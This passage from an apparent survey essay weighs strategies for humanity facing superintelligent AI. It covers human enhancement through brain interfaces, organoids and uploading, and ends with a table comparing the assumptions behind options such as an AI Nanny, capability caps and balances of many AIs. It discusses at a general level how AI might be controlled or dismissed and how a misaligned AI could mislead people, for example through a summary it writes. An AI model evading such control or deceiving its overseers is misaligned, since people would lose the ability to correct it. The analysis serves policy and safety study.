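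Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Anders Sandberg's more moderate view that legal and economic controls are not enough alone but would strengthen other measures. Hanson's system relies on a kind of collective human-machine intelligence, because markets and courts combine what many people and machines know, and Heylighen compares the global brain to a market. But in Hanson's plan people's safety comes from their rights, which could be upheld even in a market that was not very intelligent.

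### More capable people

People could try to keep up with machines instead of holding them back. Musk has long predicted that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", and he founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a similar case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, where he also objected to people becoming pets, even with kind owners. He suggested starting with software that involves its user at every step, then moving on to brain-computer interfaces and perhaps eventually to uploading, or running a copy of a human mind on a computer. If a person takes part in each decision, there is less reason to hand long-range planning to an AI.

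The plan is attractive because, as Turchin and colleagues note, a person who has become a superintelligence is one agent, so there are no longer a separate human and machine whose values have to agree. But that person's values might conflict with everyone else's. The first few people to enhance themselves could be as dangerous as a badly aligned machine, and they would have the ambitions that Heylighen thinks machines lack.

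The brain may also be too slow. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models this by assuming that a person gives real consent only when their own brain does the processing that decides the matter. The machine can do unlimited work, but its results have to pass through the brain, which can handle only so much at a time. This limits how much a person can truly agree to, however good the machine is. If someone can weigh ten decisions an hour and the attached computer proposes a million, the computer in effect makes nearly all of them.

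Kitamura also assumes that AI improves exponentially, so it soon passes any fixed ceiling. If AI's ability doubled every year, an interface that made people ten times as capable would keep them level with AI for only a little over three years, and one that made them a thousand times as capable would do so for about ten. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who supports enhancement, likewise expected it to keep people level for only a couple of extra decades.

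To raise the ceiling, Kitamura suggests adding lab-grown brain tissue, which could take part in real consent. In the model, more tissue poses a greater risk to a person's identity, so Kitamura prefers a mixture of tissue and electronics. The proposal is a mathematical sketch about technologies that barely exist, and its conclusion depends on the assumption about consent. A company director can validly approve a report after reading only the summary, but the director relies on the honesty of whoever wrote it. If an AI writes the summary, the problem of alignment returns.

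Uploading would avoid the slow connection between brain and machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy consider it the most promising kind of enhancement. If engineers could run a research team's minds at a hundred times normal speed, the team could do a century's work on AI safety in a year. Such a team would also be extremely powerful, so people would need very good reasons to trust it.

AGI will probably come before uploading. Yudkowsky compares uploading to turning a bird into a passenger aircraft while keeping it alive, when engineers could learn how flight works and build a Boeing 747. Defenders of uploading reply that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. The rapid progress of AI since then has favoured Yudkowsky's side, because developers have built very capable systems without copying a brain.

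Competition might also change uploads until they no longer resembled people. Hanson expects employers to copy the best workers many times, which would favour minds that didn't object to being copied or deleted. Bostrom imagines people replacing their skills with efficient modules that have no experiences, until no conscious beings are left. In both cases something descended from humanity would survive, but it might lack what people now value.

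Enhancing people individually doesn't require a global brain, but connecting enhanced people to one another comes closer to creating one. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss artificial links that would join several brains as closely as the two halves of one brain, which is much the same as Valentin Turchin's "superbeing". Anyone who expects enhancement to work only if brains are linked this way has accepted a version of the necessity claim.

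### What each option assumes

People could combine several of these plans. A limit on AI would give slower technologies such as enhancement more time to develop, and shared laws could support almost any of the other plans. Drexler's services might carry out the inspections for Aguirre's caps. Combining plans helps most when they fail for different reasons, which is less likely if they share assumptions.

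| Option | Technology | Politics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned superintelligence | Designers can get its goals right | Rivals build it jointly or don't attack first | Alignment succeeds before anyone builds a dangerous rival |
| AI Nanny | It can police the world but can't improve itself | Governments share control and can dismiss it | It arrives before dangerous AI does |
| Aguirre's closed gates | Inspectors can track computing, and tools give most of AI's benefits | All countries with enough chips enforce the caps | Governments act soon and keep tightening the caps |
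| Moving capability limits | Tests reveal how capable a model is and whether people can monitor it | Law or agreement binds every leading developer | Safety research catches up during each pause |
| Specialised AI services | Narrow tools do nearly as well as general agents | Buyers or governments refuse highly autonomous systems | Restrictions come before general agents dominate |
| Many AIs in balance | Defence is easier than attack, and the AIs don't share blind spots | Some of the AIs or their owners protect people | No AI gets far ahead of the rest |
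| Shared law and property | Safe AIs can enforce the law on unsafe ones | Courts protect people who have little power | Change is gradual |
| Enhanced people | Brains can gain ability while people keep their values | Enhancement is widely available | It is ready before AI is far ahead |
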